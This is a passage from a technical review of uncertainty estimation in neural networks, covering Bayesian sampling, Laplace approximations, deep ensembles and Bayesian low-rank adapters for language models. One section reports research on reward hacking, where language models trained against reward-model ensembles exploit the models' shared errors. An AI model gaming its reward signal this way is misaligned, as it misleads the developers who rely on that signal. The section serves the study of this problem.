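where h is a small step size and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves the weights towards settings that fit well, as in training, while the noise keeps them from settling there. In a long enough run with small enough steps, the time the chain spends in any region is proportional to its posterior probability. The method never needs p(D), because a constant has no gradient. Stochastic-gradient versions save time by estimating the gradient from a small batch of examples, which introduces some error. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses all the data, gives the weights momentum so that they travel far between samples, and accepts or rejects each move to correct for errors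 in the steps. No sampler can show that it has found every important region.

### The Laplace approximation on one layer

The Laplace approximation starts from the MAP setting and measures how sharply U curves around it. The more steeply U rises, the more closely the data determine the weights. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian centered at the MAP setting with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of U. For a network with 11 million weights, H would have about 10¹⁴ entries, so developers either simplify H or apply the method only to the last layer.

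In a network with two options, the earlier layers turn an input into a list of features φ, and the last layer computes the logit w·φ. If w is Gaussian with covariance Σ, the logit is Gaussian too, with mean m = w_MAP·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. Averaging the softmax probability over this Gaussian gives approximately

p = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

A logit with a mean of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 when its variance is 0. When the variance is 16, the formula divides the logit by about 2.70, which shrinks it to 1.11 and lowers the probability to 0.75. The formula works like temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input. Like temperature scaling, it can't change the answer, but it can change which inputs receive the most confidence, which can improve AUROC.

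For example, suppose there are two features and each weight has a prior variance of 16. All 100 training moles have features (1, 0), and about 95 of them are malignant, so the fitted weights are about (3, 0). Each example adds p(1 − p) ≈ 0.045 to the curvature for the first weight, whose variance falls to 1/(4.5 + 1/16) ≈ 0.22. The second feature was always 0 in training, so the second weight's variance is still 16. A new mole with features (1, 0) has a logit variance v of 0.22 and a probability of 0.95. A mole with features (1, 1) has the same mean logit but v = 16.2, so its probability is 0.75.

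This partly fixes the problem that Hein and colleagues identified, in which scaling up an input drives confidence towards 100%. If scaling the input multiplies the features by α, the logit's mean and standard deviation both grow with α, so their ratio levels off. Confidence never exceeds about 0.77 in the direction (1, 1), but it still rises to 0.9999 in the direction (1, 0), where the training data determine the weight closely.

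The variance also doesn't grow when an unfamiliar photograph produces familiar features. If the earlier layers turn a picture of a coffee stain into (1, 0), the last layer outputs 0.95 as before. A last-layer method treats the earlier weights as certain, so it can't account for mistakes in the features.

Papamarkou and colleagues note that the Laplace approximation adds no computation during training and afterwards needs only about as much as a few extra passes through the data. Like SWAG, it covers only one peak of the posterior. Its Gaussian can also fit that peak badly, and networks sampled from it may then be underconfident. Replacing the network with a linear approximation around the MAP weights reduces this problem.

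### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that a more accurate posterior did not give better predictions, though it should on average if the prior and likelihood are right. They sampled from a modified posterior proportional to exp(−U(w)/T), where T = 1 gives Bayes' rule and a lower T concentrates the distribution on the best-fitting weights. This temperature applies to the posterior, not the logits. Setting T to 0.1 is like counting every training example ten times and sharpening the prior to match.

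Their tests used a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network that judged whether film reviews were positive. At T = 1, both gave worse predictions than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Lowering the temperature improved both, and the film-review network did best at temperatures between roughly 0.01 and 0.2. Several earlier papers had also used low temperatures, in at least two cases by accident.

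Wenzel and colleagues tested whether the sampler caused the effect, but it agreed closely with HMC on artificial data for which T = 1 had to be best. Batch size did not explain the effect either. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because networks drawn at random from a standard Gaussian prior each tended to assign nearly every image to the same few classes. However, changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

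Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, traced most of the benefit of lowering the posterior's temperature to data augmentation, which means training on flipped and shifted copies of each photograph. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the benefit disappeared. The augmented copies give the network extra evidence, but the likelihood counts each photograph only once, and lowering the temperature partly compensates for this.

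Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, where none was used. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy on that task, but they used a prior variance of 1/40 and Wenzel and colleagues had used 1, so the difference in priors may matter. Aitchison suggested that dataset curation is another cause, because it makes the labels cleaner than the likelihood assumes. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation accounts for only part of the effect. The evidence points more to likelihoods that misstate how much the data reveal, with some role for the prior, than to a fault in Bayes' rule.

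### Nearly exact sampling

Izmailov and colleagues also set out to measure how far approximations that take little computation are from the true posterior. They ran HMC on 512 specialised processors and drew 720 samples for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, and the whole run needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They did not intend this as a practical method.

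The table gives some of the results. The corrupted photographs have added effects such as noise and blur. The last column measures how far each method's probabilities are from HMC's on ordinary photographs, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. HMC's own figure compares one of its chains with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Accuracy, corrupted photographs | Distance from HMC |
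|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 |
| Ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 |
| Variational inference, factorised Gaussian | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 |
| The same with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.099 |

On ordinary photographs, averaging over the posterior clearly helped. The gain over ordinary training is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment excluded data augmentation. In experiments by Wenzel and colleagues, ordinary training had reached 92.2% accuracy with augmentation and a slightly different 20-layer network. An ensemble of 50 separately trained networks was closer to HMC than the factorised Gaussian was, although many researchers regard ensembles as non-Bayesian.

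HMC had the lowest accuracy in the table on corrupted photographs, but it was still reasonably good at detecting unfamiliar images. For the same network, HMC's confidence distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the ensemble and 0.99 for a specialised method.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explained why more accurate inference could make a network more fragile. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so their input values are always zero. The weights attached to them never affect the network's predictions on the training images, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and each posterior sample contains random values for them. These weights have no effect until a test image has bright corners. If 100 such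 pixels change from 0 to 1 and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.3, every unit in the next layer receives noise with a standard deviation of 3.

Averaging over many samples does not cancel the noise, because a ReLU unit turns negative inputs into zero. Noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 therefore produces an average output of about 1.2. MAP training avoids this because weight decay pushes unused weights to zero. On heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian network was right 44% of the time and the MAP network 69%, although the Bayesian network had been more than 5 percentage points more accurate on clean ones.

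In the mole example, an unused weight in the last layer lowered confidence without changing the answer, but an unused weight in the first layer can change everything computed after it. The same problem arises whenever the training inputs have an exact linear relationship, such as two pixels that are always equal. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues improved robustness with a prior that has little variance in directions along which the training inputs never vary. This suggests that the prior is as much at fault as the averaging, but the fix requires knowing those directions.

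### Priors for weights that mean nothing

A prior is supposed to express what someone believes before seeing the data, such as a doctor's view of how common melanoma is. Nobody has such beliefs about an individual weight in a neural network, and *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that this rules out informative priors on individual weights. Most researchers give every weight the same Gaussian prior centred on zero.

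A standard Gaussian prior can strongly favour one set of weights over another even when both give the same outputs. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves the network's output the same for every input, but the prior density of the first pair is about e⁴⁹ times that of the second. Predictions depend on the prior over functions, which comes from combining the prior over weights with the architecture and is hard to foresee from the prior over weights alone.

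The exact choice of prior may matter less in practice than this suggests. Izmailov and colleagues compared three forms of prior, and accuracy on film reviews stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%. A wide range of prior variances also worked well. They concluded that architecture has more influence than the prior over weights on which functions a network favours. But these tests used inputs similar to the training data, and the black-corner problem shows that the prior can matter a great deal on inputs unlike the training data.

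Networks also have symmetries. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of 256 units has 256! orderings, about 10⁵⁰⁷, and a network with two such layers has about 10¹⁰¹⁴. Each ordering has the same likelihood and, under the usual prior, the same prior density, so the posterior has an enormous number of equally high peaks.

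Copies of one peak all make the same predictions, so an approximation that covers just one of them loses nothing by missing the rest. The copies complicate checks on a sampler, though, because two chains on different copies can look unrelated even if their predictions match. Izmailov and colleagues' HMC chains passed a standard test of agreement for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but failed it badly for some individual weights.

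A Gaussian around one peak can still miss solutions that compute different functions. How much this matters is unsettled. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, a report by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues on a November 2024 seminar, describes a conjecture by Entezari and others that ordinary training has only one minimum once swaps of hidden units are taken into account. Even if that is true, a Gaussian might be the wrong shape. *From Global to Local* (2025) points out that many changes to the weights barely affect posterior density, so the high-density region is often more like a winding ridge than an isolated hill. In its tests, stochastic-gradient samplers could recover useful information about this local shape, even without any guarantee that they explore the whole posterior.

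### Is the Bayesian approach worth the trouble?

Papamarkou and colleagues argue that these difficulties are worth overcoming. Developers can use a network's epistemic uncertainty to pass doubtful cases to a doctor and to identify which new photographs would be most useful to label. A prior lets them use existing knowledge when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine and chemistry. The posterior from one batch of data can serve as the prior for the next, so the network can keep learning without being retrained from scratch. Papamarkou and colleagues also note that Bayesian methods do not need the exchangeability that conformal prediction depends on. They accept that the amount of computation these methods require is the main obstacle to wider use.

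Sceptics within the field argued at the seminar that Bayes' theorem applies to beliefs about things in the world, whereas weights are abstract quantities without clearly defined priors. They also argued that single networks and conformal prediction often need less computation and are more practical. Participants acknowledged that other methods can sometimes provide uncertainty estimates, and saw updating a model on new data as the more distinctive benefit of Bayesian methods. Nalisnick reported that treating only part of a network as uncertain worked as well as treating all of it as uncertain. Defenders replied that the failures come from implementation, not the theorem, and that Bayesian methods are valuable for adapting a model to a small dataset.

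Bayesian methods don't have to assume exchangeability, but as Roy observed at the same seminar, their usual guarantees for prediction require a valid model and prior, and nobody can check this for a large network. A hospital with thousands of labelled scans that only wants calibrated probabilities has little reason to sample a posterior. The case for Bayesian methods is stronger when data are few or arrive gradually, or when someone must decide what to measure next.

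### Cheaper sampling

Recent work has weakened the objection that sampling takes too much compute. In *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) report that once ordinary training has found a good starting point for each chain, sampling takes about as long as that training did. It used to take 10 or 100 times as long. Starting several chains in parallel from separately trained networks also covers more of the posterior than one long chain.

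Sampling has been tested on networks far larger than those in most earlier sampling studies. For an 11-million-parameter classifier on CIFAR-10, sampling raised the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the right label from 0.74 with an ensemble to 0.77, and accuracy from 90% to 91%. For a 22-million-parameter Vision Transformer, the typical probability rose from 0.37 to 0.46 with no change in accuracy. For a 73-million-parameter network, sampling reduced a measure of calibration error from 0.014 to 0.005, but the baseline was a single network made by averaging weights along a training run, which is a weaker baseline than an ensemble.

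It is still uncertain whether sampling converges. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that sampling works across several datasets and types of network, but that a chain can look stable for a very long time before it moves elsewhere. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in a large network, and defend sampling as a better but still inexact approximation.

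The recent evidence for variational training is more mixed. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports that averaging over sampled weights gave better-calibrated predictions, but notes that earlier variational methods performed worse than Adam, a standard training algorithm, and required substantially more computation. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration* concludes that variational networks need explicit calibration, so variational training does not remove the need for the corrections that ordinary networks require.

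Sampling methods now use more computation to make predictions than to draw the samples. Every stored setting of the weights has to run on every new input, and Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as with one network, even when the work is spread over several processors. Keeping only every tenth or hundredth sample saves time but may discard useful ones. They recommend storing most of the samples and then compressing them into a small set that predicts as well. Researchers have studied this compression much less than sampling itself.

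## Why do separately trained networks together give better uncertainty estimates, and when do they fail?

The simplest way to get several plausible networks is to train the same design several times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed this as an alternative to Bayesian inference. Their recipe has four steps:

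1. Choose a loss that rewards honest probabilities, such as cross-entropy or the Brier score.
2. Make five copies of the network and give each one different random starting weights.
3. Train every copy on all the training data, each in its own random order.
4. Run all five on a new input and average their probabilities.

Older ensemble methods make the members differ by training each on a random resample of the data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on resamples made their networks worse. They also tried training on inputs altered to raise the loss, which helped on some datasets. The members don't depend on one another, so they can train at the same time on different machines.

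For numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If two networks predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 12 with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5.

On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of photographs, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten 18.7%. The average log loss fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then 0.79. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested networks trained only on handwritten digits by showing them letters. The entropy of the predictions rose much faster with more ensemble members than with more Monte Carlo dropout samples, and dropout still classified some letters as digits with near certainty.

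### What averaging does

Suppose two networks give "malignant" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for a mole that turns out to be harmless. Their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.45. The averaged prediction of 0.6 has a squared error of only 0.36. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the two predictions, and it would be the same if the mole were malignant. In general,

Brier score of the average = average Brier score of the members − variance of their predictions

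An ensemble therefore scores at least as well as its members do on average, and the gain comes from their disagreement. It can still score worse than its best member, as it does here.

Averaging the networks' predictions usually raises accuracy and lowers confidence. This helps overconfident networks, but it would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy for networks that are already underconfident, like the ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested.

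### Why random starting points are enough

We can picture training loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. Training moves downhill, so where it ends depends on where it starts. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) tested whether networks trained from different starting points give different answers or differ only in their weights.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10, showed them photographs of house numbers, and measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the mutual-information term in the entropy equation up to a constant factor. Separately trained networks scored 0.384, and snapshots from a single training run scored 0.153. Networks sampled from Gaussians fitted to one run, a method similar to SWAG, scored 0.087 when the Gaussians included correlations between weights and 0.034 when they did not. Samples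 around one solution could have quite different weights and still give similar answers. Swapping hidden units can't explain why separate runs disagree, because it leaves every prediction unchanged.

Fort and colleagues also varied the starting weights and the order of the data separately. Both made the networks disagree, but the starting weights had a larger effect. A Markov chain sampler designed to move between peaks produced less variety than training networks from different starting weights.

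Networks trained from different starting points still tend to make some of the same mistakes. If two networks each correctly sorted about 90% of photographs into ten categories, and their errors were independent, exactly one would be right on 18% of photographs, and both would be wrong with different answers on about 0.9%. They would therefore disagree on about 19% of photographs. Fort and colleagues derived this limit and found that real networks disagree less, even when they have different starting points.

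### Ensembles on corrupted inputs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with other methods on data increasingly unlike the training data. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as this difference grew.

The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) across these test sets. For each method, a quarter of the sets had an ECE below the lower quartile and a quarter had one above the upper quartile.

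| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.109 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.187 | – | – |
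| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.058 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.053 |

Dropout had a slightly lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile, but at the upper quartile the ensemble's ECE on ImageNet was less than half that of any other method. Last-layer methods, which don't account for uncertainty in the features, helped little on CIFAR-10. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five members.

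Ensembles did not always perform best. Variational inference was clearly better on handwritten digits that had been rotated or shifted sideways. When Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the input categories with random ones in an ad-click prediction task, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once that share passed 60%. Ensembles did best on a bacterial DNA test that mixed the ten classes the networks had learned with 60 others, but even their answers with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

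Ensembles have stayed near the top in later comparisons, though some methods, such as Sommer and Rügamer's sampling, did somewhat better. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* gives five networks as the common ensemble size, with diminishing returns from adding more. It also notes that the training, memory and storage required all grow in proportion to the number of networks, which is a serious obstacle for very large models.

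### Would one larger network do as well?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) accept that ensembles beat their individual members but dispute the usual explanation, that disagreement among members provides information about unfamiliar inputs that no single network could.

Abe and colleagues first split an ensemble's uncertainty as the entropy equation does, but measured disagreement by the variance of the members' predictions. Variance was higher on unfamiliar photographs, as expected, but the members were also individually less certain about them. When the researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar photographs with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was almost the same. Disagreement therefore added little information beyond the members' own probabilities.

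They then compared an ensemble of four networks with one network four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The two approaches also improved on a single small network for mostly the same photographs. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one, about as high as for two ensembles, or two single networks, of matching performance.

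A third test used well over a hundred single networks to measure how performance on ordinary photographs predicts performance on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks for accuracy, log loss, Brier score and a measure of calibration, even when they combined different architectures.

Abe and colleagues showed that a suitably chosen larger network can match an ensemble. This is compatible with the results of Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the number of filters in their networks and got no better calibration under medium or strong shift, because those results show only that making a network wider isn't always enough. Abe and colleagues note that a larger network that matches an ensemble can be hard to train, and they still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network without redesigning it.

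Ensembles can also be defended on Bayesian grounds. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Wilson and Izmailov interpret them as approximate averaging over several peaks of the posterior. Pearce and others bring ensembles closer to Bayesian inference by pulling each member's weights towards a separate random draw from the prior. Abe and colleagues reply that a true posterior should show extra variance on unfamiliar inputs, even after accounting for the uncertainty within each prediction, and that ordinary ensembles don't show it. They warn against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples, though they don't reject the Bayesian interpretation altogether.

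Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, found a mathematical reason for these results in a simplified model. Its hidden units have random weights that never change, and training adjusts only the output weights. With more units than training examples, each model can fit the data exactly. Its prediction at any input equals that of an infinitely wide model plus an error that depends on which random units it has. Dern and colleagues proved that these errors average to zero. An infinite ensemble of such models is therefore identical to one infinitely wide model, and the variance among members is

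Var[h(x)] = E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²]

where h is the prediction of one member and h∞ that of the infinitely wide model. This variance measures how much a prediction would change if the model were wider, which is different from how much it would change with more data.

If the random features are Gaussian, the ensemble variance is also proportional to a Bayesian posterior variance, but its size still depends on the network's width. With N training examples and D units, it is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1), so going from 200 units to 400 with the same six examples cuts it roughly in half. The members disagree less even though they were given no new data. With ReLU features, the ensemble variance and the Bayesian variance differed substantially across inputs.

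Dern and colleagues saw a similar but weaker pattern in ordinary neural networks trained on house prices. Their theory doesn't fully cover such networks, whose hidden units change during training. Members of an ensemble of real networks can learn to rely on different attributes of the input, which is impossible in the simplified model. However, different random starts often don't lead them to do so.

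### When every member shares the flaw

Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network can get high accuracy on such images by detecting the tube. If five networks learn to do this, they will all classify an untreated patient as healthy. Their predictions will match, so the mutual-information term will be close to zero and the ensemble will report almost no epistemic uncertainty.

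The effect of shared errors can be calculated. Suppose each of M members makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Adding members shrinks only the second term. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.9, five members have an error variance of 0.92 and a hundred have 0.901. The expected variance among the members' predictions is (1 − ρ)σ², which is 0.1 here. Someone who used that disagreement to estimate the error variance would get a value about nine times too small.

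*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) defines two networks as mechanistically similar if their performance is insensitive to the same changes in the input. Each change alters one attribute, such as an object's shape or its background.

Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, at a position that depended on the correct label. Networks trained on these photographs relied on the box, while networks trained without boxes ignored it. To try to remove this reliance, they took a network whose training photographs had boxes 60% of the time and trained it further on 2,500 photographs without any. It then classified 75.7% of box-free photographs correctly, but only 23.6% when the boxes were in random positions. When they kept the box and replaced the rest of the photograph, the network still gave the label indicated by the box 83.4% of the time.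 Testing on box-free photographs would not reveal this problem, and neither would an ensemble whose members all relied on the box.

Two separately trained networks can disagree about many individual photographs while relying on the same attributes, even if they lie in the separate regions that Fort and colleagues found. Gradually blending the weights of two such networks usually produces a rise in loss, or barrier, between them. Lubana and colleagues conjecture, with support from their experiments, that a barrier means the networks use different mechanisms, but only if it remains after matching up their hidden units. Entezari and others conjecture that matching removes the barrier between ordinary training runs, and several studies support this. Lubana and colleagues also note that networks trained on the same data often have similar biases, because training favours simple solutions.

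### Training members to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, deliberately look for different mechanisms. Suppose all the training photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds would both fit the labels. The method also needs unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use the network, including some cows on sand or camels on grass.

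A single network processes each photograph and passes the result to two or more output layers, called heads. Training makes every head fit the labelled photographs and makes the heads' answers on the unlabelled ones statistically independent. The penalty is the mutual information between two heads' answers:

KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂) )

Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because both heads could use the background and give opposite predictions. If each head predicts "cow" half the time, their mutual information is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree, and zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. Afterwards, a person labels a few photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that classifies most of them correctly.

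Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In training, waterbirds appeared only over water and landbirds only over land. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Each method used two members or heads.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the better member | 36.0% |
| Heads trained to be independent | 82.4% |

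Choosing the better member of the ordinary ensemble hardly helped, which suggests that both members relied on the background. More labels would not have fixed this, because neither member was good.

The method can find a second mechanism only if the training data allow one and the unlabelled data contain cases where the two give different predictions. On one standard test with photographs of faces, its worst-group accuracy was 55%, compared with 81% for a rival method tuned using group labels. Its heads provide alternatives to choose between, and Lee and colleagues did not show that averaging their predictions gives calibrated confidence.

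### Reward models under pressure

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers then train the language model to get high scores. This encourages reward hacking, in which the language model produces answers that score well because of errors in the reward model. An ensemble of reward models might prevent it if, when one member scores an answer too high, the others don't.

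In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this with five language models pretrained from scratch with different random seeds. They turned each into a reward model five times, with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, the 25 were almost equally good. At the largest of the three sizes, the reward models for summarization scored the summary people preferred higher 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time. Disagreement grew as a language model was trained to score well on one of them.

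The ensembles had five members and combined their scores in several ways, including the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Suppose an off-topic answer gets a score of 2 from one member and −1 from the other four. The mean is −0.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so subtracting the standard deviation gives a combined score of −1.6, and one member's mistake does little harm. If all five members give a long, unhelpful answer a score of 1.5, the standard deviation is zero and the combined score stays at 1.5.

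Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles were more robust than single reward models, especially when their members differed in pretraining and not only in later training. But errors shared by all the members still affected the language models' outputs. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs that need less computation, including ensembles whose members share most of one pretrained network. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of such ensembles would share more errors.

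*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models' errors average out to zero, a growing ensemble leads to the language model that the true reward would produce. If the members share a bias, the ensemble instead leads to the language model that is best according to the biased average. Optimisation makes shared errors more dangerous than they are in ordinary classification. A hospital encounters misleading X-rays only as often as they arrive, whereas training against an ensemble of reward models favours answers that all the members score too highly.

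An ensemble's disagreement therefore measures uncertainty only over the mechanisms its members use. If all five networks rely on the tube rather than the lung, their agreement is little more reassuring than a single network's answer.

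## Why are these methods hard to apply to very large models?

A language model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight. Five copies need 700 GB, and each answer needs five runs. A factorised Gaussian needs only 280 GB, for the means and standard deviations, but it ignores all correlations between weights. A Gaussian with correlations needs a covariance matrix of (7 × 10¹⁰)² ≈ 5 × 10²¹ entries. The full Laplace approximation has to invert a matrix of that size, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of weights (Kim and Hospedales, 2023, *BayesDLL*). The cube of 70 billion is about 3 × 10³², so a computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need roughly ten million years.

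The main obstacle to ensembles is that the members have to come from separate training runs, and developers usually pretrain a very large model only once. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, is too expensive to repeat just to see how much the results vary. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models for their study of reward models, but few groups could do the same with the largest models. Memory is a smaller obstacle, since a large company can afford 700 GB.

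### Doubt about a few added weights

Most recent work therefore treats only a small set of added weights as uncertain. After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this without changing the pretrained weights. It gives a layer with weight matrix W₀ two thin extra matrices, A and B, together known as an adapter. The layer then computes

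h = W₀a + BAa

where a is the layer's input and h its output. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 has only 65,536, because A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before, and training changes only A and B.

In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) applied the Laplace approximation to adapters. They argue that Bayesian methods are more useful in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because the datasets are much smaller and fine-tuned models are often overconfident. Their adapters for Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, had about 6 million weights, so a full covariance matrix would still have about 3.6 × 10¹³ entries.

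Their method, Laplace-LoRA, treats the matrices as independent of one another and approximates the curvature for each one by combining two smaller matrices, one from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For the matrix A in the example, these have 4,096² and 8² entries, compared with 32,768² ≈ 1.1 billion for the exact curvature. The larger one is still as big as W₀, so the method compresses it. To make predictions, the method uses a linear approximation of the model and averages over samples of the logits. It added only 1–5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning.

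*BLoB* (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation; Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) instead learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning. It uses variational inference with a factorised Gaussian over A only, and trains a single value for each entry of B at the same time. Making B random too would cause large fluctuations early in training. B starts at zero, so BA is zero at first whatever A is, and the noise in A does no harm. BLoB averages its predictions over ten samples of A.

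The table compares both methods with ordinary adapter training on Llama-2-7B. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fits a sentence, and the other two tasks consist of school science questions. The baselines differ slightly because each group trained its own.

| Task | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small training set | Laplace-LoRA | 67.4% | 67.3% | 0.312 | 0.021 |
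| | BLoB | 69.0% | 69.1% | 0.298 | 0.094 |
| Winogrande, medium training set | Laplace-LoRA | 73.4% | 73.4% | 0.230 | 0.074 |
| | BLoB | 74.5% | 73.7% | 0.206 | 0.030 |
| ARC-Easy | Laplace-LoRA | 84.7% | 85.1% | 0.134 | 0.054 |
| | BLoB | 85.7% | 85.6% | 0.131 | 0.036 |
| OpenBookQA | Laplace-LoRA | 78.7% | 78.9% | 0.161 | 0.064 |
| | BLoB | 81.5% | 81.5% | 0.126 | 0.038 |

Calibration improved greatly, and accuracy hardly changed. Part of BLoB's gain came from training with noise. On the small Winogrande set, using only the mean of A gave an ECE of 0.206, and averaging predictions over ten samples lowered it to 0.094.

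Laplace-LoRA was less dependable when other groups tried it. On ARC-Easy, Wang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.333. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, measured 0.338 with a newer model that got 95% of the questions right. With accuracy that high, such a large error can only mean that the model's confidence was far too low.

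### Fewer uncertain numbers, or no extra training

BLoB adds about 1.6 million parameters to the adapters of a 7-billion-weight model. ScalaBL, a subspace method by Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, adds only 912. It places a short list of numbers s between the two adapter matrices, so the layer's weights become W₀ + B diag(s) A, and puts a Gaussian on s alone. With rank 8, each layer has eight uncertain numbers. On the small Winogrande set, ScalaBL had an ECE of 0.089, compared with 0.079 for BLoB and 0.201 for ordinary training.

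*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called DALorRA. An adapter of rank 8 is a sum of eight simple parts, and DALorRA learns the probability that each part is switched on. It resembles Monte Carlo dropout with learned dropout rates, and it worked better than switching parts off at random.

In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) take a trained adapter, add Gaussian noise to A, and search for the highest noise level that keeps the average log loss on some training examples within 0.3% of its original value. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, this cut ECE from 0.164 to 0.116, or from 0.124 to 0.065 when starting from the means that BLoB had learned. Shi and colleagues prove that the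 search is equivalent to a form of variational inference if the loss curves upwards as noise increases. But someone still has to choose the 0.3% limit, which affects how uncertain the model appears, much as the dropout rate does in Monte Carlo dropout.

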